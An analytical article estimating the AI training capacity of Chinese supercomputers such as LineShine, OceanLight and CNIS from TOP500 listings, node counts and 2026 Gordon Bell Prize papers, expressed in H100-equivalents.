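For AI, LineShine's 16-bit speed matters more. Each node can perform 482.4 trillion FP16 operations per second, so 22,680 nodes reach 10.9 EFLOPS, or about 11,000 H100e. That is about 0.4% of the government's FP16 total for the country. Using LineShine's rating for 8-bit integers would double the result to 22,000 H100e, but the machine doesn't seem to support FP8, the format DeepSeek used.

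A machine can therefore rank far below LineShine and still be better for AI. Microsoft's Eagle ranks seventh, with a quarter of LineShine's HPL speed. Its listed core count is consistent with 1,800 servers of eight H100s each, if an H100 counts as 132 cores. Those 14,400 H100s would have about 30% more 16-bit speed than LineShine.

LineShine would still be fast enough to train a large model. At 30% of its FP16 peak, it would take about 12 days to do as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training required. But LineShine has no GPUs, so it might not reach 30% when training a language model, and scientists couldn't use the machine during the training.

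### How node counts reveal a machine's size

When a machine isn't on the TOP500, scientific papers are often the best evidence of its size. The machine's peak speed is at least the number of nodes used in a paper's run times the peak speed of one node. It could be higher, because other nodes may have been broken, reserved or busy with other jobs.

LineShine provides a test of this method because the TOP500 also lists its size. Sources give at least four different node counts for it.

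| Nodes | Origin of the number | FP64 peak (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 18,432 | A brain simulation | 2.22 |
| 20,480 | Several papers that call this the full machine | 2.47 |
| 22,680 | The core count on the TOP500 | 2.74 |
| 23,552 | A diagram of the network | 2.84 |

The TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores, which is exactly 22,680 nodes at 608 cores per node. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the brain simulation, gives the same number of nodes for the whole machine.

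Lockwood got the figure of 23,552 nodes from a diagram that Yutong Lu, the director of the Shenzhen centre, showed at the conference. The diagram implies 184 frames, which are half-cabinets with 128 nodes each. The benchmark didn't use 872 of these nodes, which may be spares or may have been faulty or not yet installed.

The 20,480 nodes fill exactly 160 frames, so they are probably a convenient large block of the machine rather than all of it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, ran their largest simulations on 20,480 nodes but give the entire system a peak of over 2.5 EFLOPS, which would take at least 20,700 nodes. Tom's Hardware pairs 20,480 nodes with the TOP500's core count, but that many nodes have only 12.45 million cores, fewer than the TOP500 lists.

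An estimate of LineShine's peak based on the 20,480 nodes that some papers call the full machine would be about 10% below the benchmarked figure. An estimate based on the 18,432 nodes used for the brain simulation would be 19% below it.

### OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS

China had exascale machines (1 EFLOPS or more) years before LineShine appeared on the list. Tom's Hardware names two that became known through papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific work on supercomputers.

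**Sunway OceanLight** is the successor to TaihuLight. With 102,400 nodes, each performing about 14 trillion FP64 operations per second, its peak would be 1.4 EFLOPS. But a 2021 simulation used 107,520 nodes, so the peak is at least 1.5 EFLOPS.

That simulation reproduced the behaviour of quantum circuits, the programs that quantum computers run, and won the Gordon Bell Prize. It reached 1.2 EFLOPS at FP32 and 4.4 EFLOPS at mixed precision. The team took 304 seconds to produce results like those of Google's Sycamore quantum chip, a task that Google had estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The 304 seconds and the speeds above come from simulating different circuits, so multiplying them doesn't give the size of either computation.

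In 2022 another team used the machine to test BaGuaLu, a system for training very large AI models. The team ran training steps for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 1 EFLOPS and showed that a model with 174 trillion would fit. The larger model has 17 times as many parameters as the one ByteDance is reportedly training, but the team was testing speed and capacity and didn't produce a finished model of that size. At 1 EFLOPS, a computation the size of DeepSeek-V3's training would have taken the machine 38 days.

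Researchers have since used OceanLight for physics and chemistry, including simulations of flames. A 2022 simulation of 2.5 million atoms on a Sunway machine ran at 64 PFLOPS, according to Xu and colleagues.

**Tianhe-3** comes from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Its owners haven't published an HPL result, so its speed is less certain than LineShine's.

**CNIS** stands for "China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer", a description used in place of the machine's undisclosed real name. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in total, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

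| Precision | Speed per accelerator (trillion operations per second) | Whole machine (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 32.7 | 1.5 |
| FP32 | 65.5 | 3.0 |
| FP16 | 470 | 21.2 |

CNIS has about half LineShine's FP64 speed but almost twice its FP16 speed, equal to 21,400 H100e. This makes it the stronger of the two for AI, although it isn't on the TOP500.

The science journalist 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, used the company's announcements and public market information to identify CNIS as the Sugon 8000, a cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. That is more than twice the number in Zhou and colleagues' paper. Sugon may have expanded the machine since the paper appeared in April, or the researchers may have called their part of it "the full machine", as others did with LineShine. The identification could also be wrong. If all 100,000 cards have the published speed, the cluster equals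 about 47,500 H100e.

The accelerators run software compatible with AMD's. Both this and the description of the main processors fit Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker with ties to Sugon. If Hygon made the chips, ChinaTalk's estimate of 26,600 H100e for all of Hygon's chips is probably too low, because the 45,056 accelerators alone would make up 80% of that total and 100,000 accelerators would exceed it.

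### The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize

On 19 November 2026 a team of ten from Chinese institutions won the Gordon Bell Prize, the first Chinese win since 2021. They calculated the behaviour of electrons in the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of atoms that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. These electrons interact so strongly that researchers have often named the calculation as a problem for future quantum computers, but the team solved a standard version of it on ordinary supercomputers.

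The program sustained 1.456 EFLOPS at FP64 on 20,480 LineShine nodes, and 5.626 EFLOPS at mixed precision, according to the prize announcement reproduced in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026). The announcement gives the FP64 speed as 58.9% of the machine's peak, but that percentage is correct only if the peak is that of the 20,480 nodes. The speed is 53% of the peak listed on the TOP500.

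Either share is very high for a scientific program. The team also adapted the program to CNIS, but the announcement doesn't give a speed for that machine. It doesn't give the calculation's running time either, so the total number of operations is unknown. At the FP64 speed, the calculation would have had to run for almost seven hours to perform as many operations as the HPL benchmark.

### Other full-scale scientific runs

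Scientists at the conference in June said they had submitted 14 papers based on work on LineShine for the 2026 prize, and three became finalists. The computations in the published LineShine papers are of very different kinds, and their speeds range from 1% to almost 60% of the machine's peak.

**Quantum simulation of materials.** Xu and colleagues simulated the electrons in a silicon crystal of 100 million atoms, ten times the previous record. With the usual method, doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation eight times as long. But an electron's behavior depends mainly on its immediate surroundings, so the researchers divided the crystal into overlapping blocks that the computer could solve separately. Doubling the number of atoms then only doubles the work.

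The calculation used 20,480 nodes and took 1,083 seconds, including setup. It sustained 158 PFLOPS at FP64, about 6% of the peak, although one step reached 1.31 EFLOPS. The slowest part performs about one operation for every byte it reads from memory. A node could perform about 15 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so memory speed alone limits this part to around 6% of the peak.

The same group simulated 200 million silicon atoms in 38 minutes. Their longest run took almost two hours and modelled 11 million atoms at the boundary between lithium metal and the solid material inside a new type of battery. It showed how the two react, and the results agreed with laboratory measurements.

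A faster run can simulate a smaller system. A 2023 calculation on the American supercomputer Frontier ran four times as fast as the silicon run but covered only 74,000 atoms. Xu and colleagues simulated about 1,400 times as many because their method needs far fewer operations per atom.

Feng and colleagues used 18,432 nodes to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many connections between neurons as a human brain has. The program sustained 24 PFLOPS, about 1% of the nodes' FP64 peak, and the main computation took about 49 minutes.

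The speed is low because a brain simulation does little arithmetic and mainly passes on signals, in messages that average 357 bytes, far too small to use the network efficiently. Memory is another limit, so the program regenerates the connections from a random seed whenever a neuron fires instead of storing every synapse. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

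The model is the size of a human brain but doesn't function like one. Brain scans determine how likely different regions are to be connected, and within those probabilities the individual connections are random. The strength of these connections never changes, so the model can't learn.

**Magnetic skyrmions.** A skyrmion is a tiny whirl in a material's magnetic pattern. Engineers hope to use skyrmions to store data. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated how skyrmions form in a crystal of iron and germanium. An AI model predicted the forces on each atom and on its magnetic direction, which takes much less computation than a quantum calculation at every step.

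The largest run simulated 1.34 trillion atoms at 43.3 PFLOPS, a little under 2% of the peak of the 20,480 nodes it used. A smaller run with 168 billion atoms reached the top speed of 48.5 PFLOPS, although that speed appears alongside the 1.34 trillion figure in the abstract.

Each step of the largest run took about 24 seconds. Steps in such simulations typically cover about a millionth of a nanosecond, so simulating one nanosecond would take LineShine more than nine months. The run shows that the machine can handle this many atoms, but the changes that interest the researchers take nanoseconds, and studying them would require a much smaller crystal.

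**Training AI models for chemistry.** Zhou and colleagues trained models that predict the forces between atoms in many kinds of material. The forces are derivatives of the energy, so training requires second derivatives, and it needs FP32 for accuracy. Their largest model has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active. Training ran at 1.2 EFLOPS on LineShine (24% of its FP32 peak) and 1.05 EFLOPS on CNIS (36% of its FP32 peak).

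But the team fully trained only its smallest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, because time and computing capacity were limited. It ran the larger models just long enough to measure their speed. The highest speeds also required more data per training step. With a fixed amount of data per step, using eight times as many nodes made training only about four times as fast.

**Compressing satellite images.** Another LineShine paper in Lockwood's notes describes a generative AI model that compresses Earth-observation data by up to 10,000 times. Its title calls the training "exascale", which implies a speed of at least 1 EFLOPS but doesn't show how many operations the training took.

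### Why a high speed doesn't mean a large computation

The next table compares speed with total operations where both are known. For the two materials simulations, the last column is the speed multiplied by the full running time. These totals are upper limits because the programs ran more slowly outside the main calculation.

| Run | Machine and nodes | Precision | Sustained speed (PFLOPS) | Duration | Total FLOP |
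|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL benchmark | LineShine, 22,680 | FP64 | 2,198 | 4.5 hours | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Prize-winning chemistry | LineShine, 20,480 | FP64 | 1,456 | unknown | unknown |
| Training for chemistry, 1,000 steps | CNIS, 5,632 | FP32 | 1,048 | about 47 minutes | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Battery materials | LineShine, number not given | mostly FP64 | 97 | 1.9 hours | up to 6.7 × 10^20 |
| 100 million silicon atoms | LineShine, 20,480 | mostly FP64 | 158 | 18 minutes | up to 1.7 × 10^20 |
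| Brain model | LineShine, 18,432 | not given | 24 | 49 minutes | about 7 × 10^19 |
| Skyrmions, largest run | LineShine, 20,480 | FP64 | 43 | unknown | unknown |

The battery simulation was slower than the silicon one but probably did more operations, because it ran more than six times as long. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 5,000 times as many operations as the most the battery simulation could have done. AI developers run their chips for weeks on one job, while scientists usually share a supercomputer with many other groups and get all of it only briefly. A run of less than an hour is also less likely to be interrupted by a breakdown, so it is weak evidence of how the machine would perform over a month.

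The papers also define speed differently. Xu and colleagues divide the operations by only the time spent in the main solver. Zhou and colleagues' figures cover the training loop but not startup. Leaving out parts of a run can make a substantial difference. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the brain model along with the number of nodes, the main simulation kept 91% of its efficiency, but the whole program, including startup and shutdown, kept only 77%.

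### Why the figures are hard to check

HPL has a fixed formula for the number of operations and tests whether its answer is correct. Scientific programs have no such standard. Xu and colleagues calculated the number of operations from the equations they solved, Chen and colleagues estimated it with a model of their program, and Zhou and colleagues used software that counts operations during the run. A method that performs unnecessary operations can achieve more operations per second without producing a result sooner.

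Some of the papers also contain errors or unfinished parts. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the table comparing the accuracy of two AI models has a note that the values are "placeholders pending final validation". One passage gives the crystal's dimensions in the wrong unit, making each side ten times too short.

Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that one pass through all 473 million samples would take either about 12 hours or almost four days. They counted 2.97 × 10^21 operations in 1,000 training steps, which would take about 47 minutes at the speed they report for CNIS. They say these steps covered 30 million samples, which gives the 12-hour estimate. But elsewhere they say CNIS processed at most about 4,000 samples per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps would cover only about 4 million samples, which gives the four-day estimate. The difference matters because their abstract says the system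 reduces training "from weeks to hours".

Repeating a full-scale run would require access to the machine, but Xu and colleagues published their program, so other groups can run it on smaller problems. Xu's co-authors include researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using LineShine productively. The evidence that LineShine works as described is therefore stronger than the evidence for CNIS, whose owners haven't confirmed its name.

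### What papers can't show about classified machines

A paper appears only if the machine's owner allows it. Papers can therefore prove that a machine existed and had at least a certain number of nodes, but a lack of papers doesn't prove that there are no other machines. A computer used only for weapons design or codebreaking might never appear in a paper. Even for known machines, the published work may be a small part of what they do. El Capitan, for example, belongs to the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and its TOP500 ranking doesn't show what it calculates.

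Satellite images might help find a hidden machine the size of LineShine, which uses 42 MW, as much as the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus. But the cooling equipment wouldn't show whether the building held a classified supercomputer or an ordinary data centre.

Secret scientific machines probably have little effect on estimates of China's AI capacity. Ten more machines like LineShine would add about 110,000 H100e, or 4% of the government's national FP16 total. Ten more like CNIS, with 45,056 accelerators each, would add 8%.
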